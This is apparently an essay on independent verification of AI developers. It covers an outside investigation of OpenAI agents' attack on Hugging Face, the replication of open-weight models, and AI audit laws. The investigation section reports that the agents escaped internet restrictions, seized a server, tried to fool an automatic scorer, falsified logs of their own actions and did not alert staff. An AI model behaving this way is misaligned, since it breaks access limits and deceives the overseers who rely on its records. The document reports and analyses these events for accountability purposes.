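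These delays make a company's silence weaker evidence that nothing has happened. If such break-ins happened once a month and each victim learned of it after 84 days, an average of 2.8 victims (84 ÷ 30) would be unaware at any time. A developer that has reported nothing for three months may not have looked yet.

### Six days at OpenAI

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR and Redwood Research published a joint 91-page analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the outside work. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and both sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they hid their actions. They did not cover how the behaviour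 arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well the safeguards had worked or whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. METR took no payment, as usual, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits.

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The investigators received about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and then about 200 more. The full record of the agents' messages to one another arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote a draft saying they could not reach confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back for two more days.

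During the second visit they tested whether their transcripts were complete:

1. They picked 100 messages at random from the agents' shared message board.
2. They found that 15 of these concerned the attack.
3. They searched the transcripts for the agents that had written those 15, and found three.

OpenAI's more careful search found six. Fifteen messages are too few for a good estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity. It invited the team back a third time and supplied another 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. The final set covered a little over 90 per cent.

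The extra records changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had falsified the records of their own actions. They found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total. All the fakes they found were small experiments, but they could not rule out more skilful ones, which would be harder to detect. If they had stopped after the planned two days, they would have missed the falsification.

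Six days was also far too short for the three investigators to read the more than one thousand very long transcripts, so they gave most of the analysis to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. They did not catch it lying, but one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not work for OpenAI and were not paid by it, but their analysis relied heavily on its model.

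Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had restricted access to it, and they could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Instead, they interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and asked the company for whatever else they needed. OpenAI could also delete non-public information from the report, and it allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from deletions they mention, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. To their credit, they also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders influenced their judgment as they drafted and edited the report, though they stand by their findings.

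### Where the two reports differ

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it, but their account differs from OpenAI's on why the agents attacked. OpenAI writes that the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, and Fortune (2026) had described the attack in much the same way in July. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers they had not earned.

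The accounts overlap more than this suggests. The investigators had Sol label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Sol labeled 97 of them as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. If they are right about the main motive, though, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

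The investigators also looked for agents that had thought of alerting a person. They found between three and six, and none of them did so.

OpenAI's report contains damaging facts that the outsiders had no mandate to investigate. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the unauthorised message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were misusing an internal server, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of the server. OpenAI shut it down, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day agents were on the internet again. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

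OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. This may be true, but the investigators' remit did not include OpenAI's fixes, so neither report contains independent confirmation of it.

OpenAI's account changed over the summer. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach notes that OpenAI updated it several times, including to say that its forthcoming model Astra was not involved. He argues that dated corrections are a strength, since readers can see what a company knew and when. The August report disclosed that on 19 July another model from Astra's family had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI treats that as separate from the Hugging Face attack, so the two statements are consistent, but someone who had read only the first would have been too reassured.

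Hugging Face's report, published on 29 July, is the best check on OpenAI's because it draws on records that OpenAI did not control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it more technical than OpenAI's, with code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. She also notes that OpenAI left out the exact instructions it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues give only the gist of those instructions, which was that agents should use one specified method and would fail if they used another. Wijk and colleagues' transcripts match Hugging Face's account of when the company cut the agents off.

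### Pauses, a hearing and an inquiry

On 25 July OpenAI stopped training and running the research model and the models derived from it. In August it paused some of its other training for two weeks. In September, after another agent got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models.

In October a parliamentary committee in Sydney questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted its initial responses "fell short". Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Kwon said OpenAI now monitors tests in real time, and that this had allowed it to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. If so, OpenAI can disclose much faster than in the Medicare case. Dave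 Orr of Anthropic told the same hearing that his company had searched hundreds of millions of records and found no similar cases on Australian sites, but the committee had no evidence for this beyond his testimony.

OpenAI is unlikely to face a penalty. Australia's federal police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. In November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including a duty to report such incidents, and it plans legislation for 2027. Later that month the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare breach by 12 August.

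An official confirmed on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack.

### Candour, or what came out anyway

The Medicare case is the best evidence that developers are candid. Services Australia had noticed nothing in almost three months, and only OpenAI had the agent's records. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out that disclosure was entirely at OpenAI's discretion. OpenAI could probably have kept quiet without consequences. The company also disclosed warnings it had missed, and it gave the investigators more records after they showed that the first set was inadequate.

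The dates support a less generous reading of the developers' disclosures. The public learned of the Hugging Face attack from the victim, and of the Gemini incident from the press. When OpenAI published its report on 26 August, it had known about the Medicare breach for about two weeks but had not told Australia. The investigators' last visit also came after OpenAI had recorded that breach, but the terms of their investigation excluded whether the Hugging Face attack was part of a wider pattern.

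Both readings can be right. OpenAI's reports have mostly held up where others could check them, but they did not yet cover every incident, and a hospital or ministry deciding whether to use an agent needs to know about the others too. A developer's disclosures are therefore fairly good evidence of what happened in the incidents they describe, but poor evidence of how many incidents there were.

### What an air accident investigator would have

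The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates airliner crashes in the United States. Its powers differ from METR's and Redwood's at almost every step of an investigation.

| | Air accident | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|
| How investigators get involved | The airline must notify the NTSB immediately | OpenAI invited them |
| Who sets the scope | The NTSB | OpenAI set the dates, and both sides agreed the questions |
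| Who holds the evidence | The NTSB takes custody of the wreckage and flight recorders | OpenAI, which supplied copies |
| Who controls the report | The NTSB's board members vote on its findings | The investigators, subject to OpenAI's deletions |
| What happens to recommendations | The Department of Transportation must answer those addressed to it within 90 days | OpenAI's fixes were out of scope |

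The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. Engineers from the manufacturer and the airline help examine the evidence because they know the aircraft best. OpenAI's researchers could help with an AI investigation without making it worthless, provided somebody else were in charge. But the records in this case were much easier to tamper with than a flight recorder. By 19 July, agents had gained control of the server that held their messages, and OpenAI copied the messages on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think the agents are unlikely to have altered them, but cannot be certain.

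According to The Decoder, METR had proposed a fuller inquiry into the causes of AI misbehaviour, which it thought could take weeks or months. An air accident investigation can take a year or more. METR would have examined whether particular training runs had produced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, but OpenAI did not agree to include those questions in the August investigation.

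In aviation, pilots and controllers can also report near misses confidentially to a system that NASA runs, separately from the regulator that could punish them. The alert of 27 June was a near miss, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A similar channel would have helped only if someone at OpenAI had thought the alert worth reporting, but the staff on call had judged it too minor to stop a test.

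## Open weights and open training runs: what outsiders can check and rebuild

METR and Redwood Research had to ask OpenAI for each batch of records about the Hugging Face attack. Some developers publish enough for outsiders to check many claims without asking. They release their models' weights, and a few also release the training data, the code, the logs and the *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

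### What each kind of release lets outsiders test

Marin, a project that trains language models in public, calls a model "open weights" if anyone can download the weights, and "open source" if the training code and data are public too. A *fully open model* also comes with its checkpoints.

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can test | What still rests on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
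| Answers to queries | How the model behaves and scores today | Which version is answering, and everything about its training |
| Weights | The scores of a fixed version, what happens inside it, and what further training brings out | What the model learned from, how, and at what cost |
| Weights, data and code | Whether the data contain test questions, and whether the method works again | Whether these are the data and code the developer used |
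| All of these, with checkpoints and logs | When a behaviour appeared, and whether retraining from a checkpoint gives similar results | Experiments the developer left out |

Most releases provide only the weights. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 releases on what they disclosed about *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. All 14 open-source releases provided the training code and enough information to replicate the data, while none of the 27 open-weight releases provided either. Only two of the 41 met the standard for reporting the computation used in the final run.

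Releases can also be partial. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) provides weights for 16 models but only recipes and results for another 48 training runs. Anyone who wants to examine the models from those runs has to train them again.

The simplest test is to repeat a published score. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and six smaller models trained on R1's output. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) repeats the test for the smaller models on four benchmarks, and nearly all the scores are within five points of those DeepSeek reported. The largest gap was on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, where one model scored 63.0 per cent and DeepSeek had reported 70.0.

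DeepSeek asked each question between 4 and 64 times but didn't specify the number for each benchmark. With 4 tries per question, the standard deviation due to chance could be as much as 4.6 points, but with 64 it could be no more than 1.1. Hugging Face used 64. The 7-point gap could therefore be about one and a half standard deviations, which is unremarkable, or more than four, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

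*Open-R1*, an early progress update from Hugging Face, reported that one of the models scored 85.8 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. The project later reported 88.6 for the same model, and DeepSeek had reported 89.1. Because the weights are public, anyone can rerun the test with different settings to find out why the scores differ.

Weights also let researchers examine a model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes such work on a family of fully open models from Swiss public institutions. Researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that read the activations, to detect when a model was making something up. The probes worked on Meta's Llama 3.1 but failed on the smaller Apertus model, because its activations grew about a hundredfold towards the deeper layers. After corrections, the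 probe had an AUC of 0.90. Another probe detected when the model was about to start repeating itself. Xu and colleagues nevertheless "do not claim to understand" what goes on inside their models.

### Marin's leaked test questions

Marin's 32-billion-parameter model is an example of what access to the data can add. Near the end of its training in 2025, it scored 54.7 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, about 22 points below the weakest model in the comparison. It scored much higher when the team formatted the questions differently.

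The Marin team traced its model's low GSM8K score to the training data. A file of GSM8K test questions had come in with Dolmino, a data collection the project had reused. The team had changed its software to skip the file, but an older copy remained on the computers. Leaked questions usually raise a score, but the leaked solutions were written in a different format from the standard test, and the model became worse at the standard format. Someone who saw only the low score would have had little reason to suspect a leak.

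The team returned to the checkpoint at step 160,000 and repeated the last sixth of training with cleaner mathematics data and a better way of shuffling the text. The GSM8K score rose to 69.1, and the average over 19 tests rose from 63.0 to 65.2. Marin changed the data and the shuffling together, and added some programming text later, so the comparison can't show how much each change helped. Following Schneider's rule for climate modellers, to make one change at a time, would have required extra runs.

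Marin also published its failures. After about 70,000 steps the training became unstable, and neither limiting the size of each update nor switching to another training algorithm fixed it. People following the run online disagreed about whether it could be saved. The team then changed part of the network's design, and the instability disappeared. Accounts like this let people outside the big companies learn what a failing run looks like. On most days one person was enough to keep the run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

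### What an open run costs

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of the cost of a model. The team, mainly at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, released the data, code, checkpoints and logs. Training and testing their 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including 47 days for pretraining and two short stages that followed. At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 days cost $2.75 million.

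The figure excludes the experiments on smaller models that the team used to develop the recipe. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82 per cent of a training effort is exploratory. If that applied here, the whole effort would have cost about $15 million. Similarly, Xu and colleagues logged about 2 million chip-hours for the main Apertus training runs, out of 9 million allocated to the project.

After a further 21 days of training on 224 chips, the Olmo model scored 78.1 per cent on the 2025 AIME problems. Qwen 3, an open-weight model of the same size from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 70.9. Olmo did worse on difficult science questions, scoring 57.5 per cent to Qwen's 67.3. Ai2 ran these tests itself, but anyone can repeat them.

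### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek published R1's weights and described its method, but did not release the training code or data. Others therefore had to rebuild those parts, as OpenFold had done for AlphaFold.

The most surprising claim about the method concerned R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model without example solutions, using only rewards for correct answers and for following a set format. If the model wrote eight answers to a mathematics problem and two were right, training made those two more likely and the other six less likely. Over many problems, the model began to check its own work and try other approaches. Its text was hard to read and mixed languages, so for R1 DeepSeek alternated between rewards and example solutions.

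Hugging Face set out to rebuild the process in three steps:

1. Train a small model on R1's answers, as DeepSeek had done for its six smaller models.
2. Reproduce R1-Zero's training from rewards alone.
3. Take a pretrained model through the full sequence of example solutions and rewards.

R1's answers averaged 6,000 tokens (pieces of words), or roughly ten pages, and Hugging Face used 32 H100s at a time to generate them. In May 2025 it announced that it had completed the first step by training a 7-billion-weight model on 350,000 of R1's worked answers, starting from the same base model DeepSeek had used. The table compares the two models' scores, in per cent.

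| Test | DeepSeek's small model | Hugging Face's rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 51.3 | 52.7 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 93.5 | 89.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.4 | 52.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.4 | 39.4 |

Three scores matched to within two points, and the fourth fell 4.5 points short. This confirms that the recipe for making small models from R1's answers works, but not the method for making R1 itself, because the rebuild relied on R1 for the answers. The project has not marked the second or third step complete in its log.

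Smaller experiments have tested the idea behind R1-Zero. The TinyZero project reported similar self-checking behaviour in a 3-billion-weight model for less than $30, and a group in Hong Kong found that reasoning emerged in a 7-billion-weight model. But *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concluded that the best way to design the training algorithm and rewards remained underexplored.

Ettinger and colleagues point out that experiments of this kind usually start from open-weight models whose pretraining data nobody outside the developer has seen. If those data included the test questions, rewards might only help the model recall answers from pretraining. In some experiments, meaningless rewards worked as well as real ones. Ai2 therefore repeated the experiment with its own Olmo base model, after checking the reward questions against the pretraining data and removing overlaps.

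Outsiders could check DeepSeek's spending only roughly. Several people estimated how much computing V3, the model R1 was built on, should have needed, and Hugging Face reports that DeepSeek's figures seemed to be the right order of magnitude. This kind of estimate would reveal a tenfold exaggeration but not necessarily a twofold one.

### Why a second run gives a different model

Training starts with random weights and processes the text in a random order, both determined by a number called the *seed*. A run with another seed ends with different weights, even if the data and code are identical. Many sets of weights can fit the same text about equally well, whereas two muon groups can expect their results to approach a single number because the theory has one answer.

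A replication can succeed in performance, in behaviour or in method. Matching the original's scores is the easiest. Two models that each get 80 of 100 questions right may fail on entirely different questions, so that one is right and the other wrong on 40 of the 100. A hospital needs a match in behaviour if it wants to know whether a particular fault will recur. A scientist testing whether a training technique works needs the technique to help again, but the individual answers can differ.

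Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared behaviour directly. They measured how far apart two models' probabilities for the next token were, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to each token. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent and the other gives them 60 and 40, D is about 0.23. Both models rank the same token first, so a test that compares only their top choices would miss the difference. Models trained with different seeds quickly became alike, then moved apart, and then slowly converged again. The larger models converged again faster, and the smaller ones never did. Predictions converged less reliably for rare words and words that carry meaning, such as nouns, than for common grammatical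 words.

Average scores vary less between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model learns language better if it first trains on artificial strings of brackets. Without the brackets, three versions of a 3-billion-weight model with different seeds averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5. The brackets added 1.7 to 1.9 points each time. On a grammar test, however, the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 to a gain of 0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tried a similar technique on several languages and found that some set-ups helped in one run and hurt in another.

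A replication may also fail by chance. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 runs with new seeds to five existing models of between 14 million and 410 million weights. Training mostly went the same way, but a few runs were outliers. Someone who had trained only an outlier might have wrongly concluded that the original result was false. Repeating runs guards against this, but researchers often can't afford it. Even the 3-billion-weight study ran most of its main experiments once.

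### Faults that pass from model to model

Few open models are trained from scratch. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and found that models in the same family significantly resemble one another. One IBM model had 146 descendants. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) traced 143 models to a single 7-billion-weight Qwen model. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5, together they would provide slightly less evidence than two independent models.

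Model family trees record only part of what a model inherits. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if it takes over the other's weights. A model trained from scratch on R1's answers would therefore be unrelated to R1, though it may have learned R1's mistakes. Data can also carry faults, as Dolmino's test questions did. Software can reconstruct a family tree, but the method in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that no ancestor is missing from the collection, which outsiders can seldom verify.

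Apertus 1.5, whose developers published all their data, sometimes claims that another organisation made it, particularly in less widely used languages. Xu and colleagues checked the data from the later stages of training and found nothing that taught it this. They suspect it learned the claim from text written by other models, either on web pages or in published reasoning examples, since other research has found that models can pick up traits from data with no visible sign of them. This is plausible but unproven. Because the data are public, another group with enough computing power could test it by removing the suspected text and retraining.

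### Closed versions and misuse

Testing an open model reveals little about a closed one, even from the same company. Tests of Google's open Gemma models can't establish how Gemini behaves, because Gemini has different weights and runs behind Google's filters and monitoring. The same weights can also behave differently in different software. When Apertus 1.5 launched, some hosting software mishandled the model's requests to use outside tools, so hosting companies did not let customers combine tools with the model's reasoning mode. Users of a hosted model therefore need tests of the service as well as the weights.

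The strongest objection to releasing weights is that anyone can train away a model's refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. Xu and colleagues accept this, and before releasing Apertus they made versions with the refusals removed, gave outside evaluators access to them, and tested what help those versions could give with weapons and other serious harms. They say the main defence against malicious use is the models' limited ability, not their training to refuse. People must also accept a usage policy before downloading the weights, but that won't stop someone who intends to break it.

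This defence weakens as open models improve, and in cyber tasks the best of them are only six to seven months behind closed ones. For a model like Apertus, the benefits of openness probably outweigh the risk. Public bodies can run it without depending on a vendor, read the principles its developers trained it to follow, and retrain it if they disagree. For a model able to carry out serious cyberattacks, giving selected evaluators supervised access to the weights would allow many of the same tests without giving attackers the weights.

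### Shared computers

Public computing could let more people attempt large training runs. The Apertus team trained on Alps, a supercomputer that Swiss researchers share, but for about two weeks another project needed the whole machine, so the team could train only at night and at weekends. Marin ran on Google's chips and had to change hardware when spare capacity ran short. Such a project also depends on a company whose models it might want to criticise.

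Ai2 argues for shared computing in its announcement that its OMAI computing infrastructure is in service. It says that when a company keeps its experiments private, others pay to learn the same lessons again, whereas published data and checkpoints remain useful after training ends. In Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, one of Olmo's developers argues that fully open models must also compete on performance, not just replicate models that are six to twelve months old.

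That is a sensible aim for attracting users, but checking a model requires replicating its training. Repeating Olmo 3's training with three new seeds would cost about $8 million at Ai2's price and show how much of the model's behaviour comes from the recipe and how much from chance. A public programme could reserve computing time for such repeats, which developers have little commercial reason to pay for.

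## Audit laws and agreements: what an auditor would have to supply

So far frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves whether outsiders may inspect their records. Illinois has now passed a law that requires an outside check from 2028, and other governments have adopted weaker or different rules. These rules mostly concern *audits*, in which an outsider examines a developer's claims, records and practices against a stated standard. An evaluator usually tests a model, but an auditor can also check whether the company followed its own rules.

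### What the laws and the accord require

Large AI developers in the United States will face their first compulsory independent audits in Illinois, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the Illinois General Assembly passed as SB 315, covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model. From 1 January 2028 each must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it assesses and reduces the risk that a model will contribute to a catastrophe, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. Each company must also hire an auditor every year to check that it has complied.

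The auditor therefore judges the company partly against rules the company wrote, including its own threshold for when a model becomes dangerous. A developer that sets a lax threshold and sticks to it can pass. In Florida, by contrast, the state commission writes the standards for hurricane models. The auditor's report must describe any material departures from the requirements, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the auditor's methods and what information the auditor saw. Within 30 days the company must publish the report, with trade secrets and other sensitive details redacted, and send the same version to the state.

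A company that skips the audit or violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can sue. Both sums are tiny compared with what the largest developers spend on computing.

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring frontier developers to hire one. SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating *independent verification organisations*. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. From 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone who is not on a state register from selling the kinds of AI audit it covers, and auditors who break its rules can lose their registration. The digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026)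 shows that an earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law stops them only from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit.

New York dropped the audit requirement from its RAISE Act. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul thought the bill's obligations were broad and not specific enough, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it closer to California's existing frontier AI law. The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to publish a framework and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but developers don't have to involve any. The maximum fines are the same as in Illinois.

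Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the company's documents do not settle whether it complies with the Act or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can also require changes, have the model withdrawn, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026.

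Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is at least as safe as one already assessed. They are also exempt if they have searched for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. There are few such evaluators, so this second exemption could matter a good deal.

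In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an "independent external auditor or evaluator" and a board committee to receive the reports, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also can't replace the Illinois audits, because Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its own only if they include equivalent audits and incident reporting, and the accord's four commitments do not mention reporting incidents.

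| | Who picks and pays the checker | What the developer must show | Are the findings published? | What follows from a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | The developer | That it met its legal duties and followed its own framework | Yes, with redactions | The state can sue over the breach the auditor found |
| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | The developer, if it wants an audit | Nothing | Not necessarily | A court can consider the audit in a lawsuit |
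| New York | No audit required | Its framework and summaries of its own risk assessments | Only the developer's summaries | No audit, so no finding |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, or the developer under the Code | That it has assessed and reduced serious risks | Not necessarily | Required changes, withdrawal or a fine |
| White House accord | The developer | That its controls work as intended | Not necessarily | The board committee sees that the company fixes the problem |

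Only the EU's rules let someone other than the developer choose who does the checking. Only Illinois requires a published audit report, and as of December 2026 nobody has carried out a compulsory audit under its law.

### Evidence and the claims it can support

None of these laws specifies how much evidence an auditor needs to reach a particular conclusion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this with four *AI Assurance Levels*. Miles Brundage works at AVERI, which promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them have an interest in the practice growing.

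| Level | What the auditor gets | A claim this could support | What could still be wrong | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months of queries to several versions, the model's reasoning text, some interviews and the company's own statements | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | The model may have abilities that take skill to bring out, and staff may ignore the written policies | $300,000 to $600,000 |
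| 2 | Months of deeper access, with samples of logs, decision records, past incidents and interviews across the company | The company's tests give the results it reported, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems may lie outside the samples, or the company may be hiding a training run | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years of full access to every model, with continuous monitoring and an account of all computing | The company has done no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Somebody may have tampered with the monitoring or the hardware | Several million dollars a year |
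| 4 | Tamper-evident records, unannounced inspections and several separate teams | The company kept to a restriction even if it was trying to cheat | The company may have found a wholly new way to evade checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that the cost estimates are very uncertain. They regard Level 1 as the best of existing practice and recommend that the most advanced companies move to Level 2 soon. In January 2026 they thought Level 3 might be feasible by early 2027 and Level 4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment.

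The Illinois law requires something like a Level 2 conclusion, because an auditor can't say whether a company followed its framework without looking at what staff did. A Level 2 audit would cost about as much as the maximum fine for skipping the first audit. A company that cared only about money might therefore skip it, although fines for later violations are up to three times as high and the bad publicity might cost more.

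Moving from Level 1 to Level 2 means relying on samples instead of the company's word, so it matters who draws the sample. Suppose a developer ran 40 safety tests and misreported four. An auditor who reruns five tests chosen at random has a 57 per cent chance of missing all four. Rerunning 15 cuts that chance to 14 per cent. If the developer chooses which tests the auditor reruns, neither figure applies, because it can leave out the four it misreported. Wijk and colleagues drew their own random sample of the agents' messages at OpenAI and learned from it how many transcripts they were missing.

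On the same scale, a Level 2 audit might not have uncovered the Medicare breach. The auditor would have seen the company's list of past incidents, but OpenAI itself overlooked that breach for weeks. To say that there were no other incidents, an auditor would need to search the records independently, which is closer to Level 3.

OpenAI's November agreements with embedded evaluators seem to fall between Levels 1 and 2. The evaluators get access to internal models and some monitoring records, as at Level 2, but each agreement is short-term and covers a narrow subject. Nobody has yet tried Level 3 at a frontier developer. For Level 3, Brundage and colleagues also want someone other than the audited company to pay. The Illinois law permits this but doesn't require it.

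### Whether access makes outsiders equal to insiders

Access helps an auditor only if outsiders can understand what the developer hands over. Lo argues that, with equal access to the training process, outsiders understand an opaque model as well as insiders do. There is good reason to believe this, since the developer's own staff can't read its reasons off the weights either. Their advantage is knowing what data went in, what the team tried and how the tests came out, and they could share all of that.

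The case of Marin's leaked test questions supports Lo. The team traced its model's bad score to the training data, and anyone else with the same files and logs could have done so. An outsider may even do better. At Sandia, the British reviewer who spotted the mathematical error in a safety system had never worked on weapons systems.

The weapons laboratories also provide the best evidence against Lo. Because Los Alamos and Livermore relied on their developers' memories, a reviewer with every file would still have lacked some of what the developers knew. AI developers probably also know things they haven't written down. Suppose an engineer has learned from three failed runs that a sudden dip in training error usually means duplicated data. She checks for duplicates whenever she sees a dip, but she has never recorded the rule. An auditor who sees the same dip in the complete logs thinks the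 model is improving.

Lo's argument could still hold if equal access included working alongside the engineers. The auditor would then learn the rule about dips from them, as young weapons designers learned from older ones. But this takes months or years, and Transluce's agreement with OpenAI lasts six weeks. So the argument seems right about the model, which nobody understands from the inside, but too optimistic about the process that made it.

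An auditor would therefore need time to question the company's staff, and people of its own who have trained large models. Illinois requires the auditor to have experience with experts in the *safety* of frontier models, but those experts may never have trained one. The law also gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" but does not mention interviews, so a company could comply by handing over documents without providing anyone to explain them.

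### The precedent of financial auditing

Investors can't inspect a company's books, so they rely on an auditor whom the company pays. This arrangement failed badly at the energy company Enron, which in 2000 paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved accounts that kept large debts and losses in partnerships outside Enron's books. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for earlier years by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt.

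Enron's fees were well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole had far more to lose from a scandal than from losing the client. But the Houston partners who dealt with Enron depended on it heavily. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off Enron matters. Andersen's staff shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but the firm had already collapsed.

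Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Companies still pay their auditors, but independent directors, rather than managers, now hire them. Audit firms may not sell most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and the partner in charge has to change every five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a levy.

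The PCAOB's inspectors review a selection of finished audits and check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. Across all firms, they found too little evidence in 40 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2022, 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. For the four largest firms, the figure fell from 26 per cent in 2023 to 20 per cent in 2024. A deficiency doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, and the inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, these auditors had detailed standards, professional training and two decades of inspections, none of which the first auditors of frontier AI will have.

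Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. California's new laws partly provide this, since the state will be able to suspend a verification organisation or remove an auditor from its register. But neither law requires the state to routinely reopen finished audits, which is how the PCAOB found audit deficiencies.

Illinois's independence rule also leaves a gap that Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to close. It bars an auditor if the auditor or the company it audits has a "financial interest" in the other, but it doesn't define the term. Accenture runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and a lawyer could argue that this does or doesn't count. California's rule is broader because it also covers business relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence.

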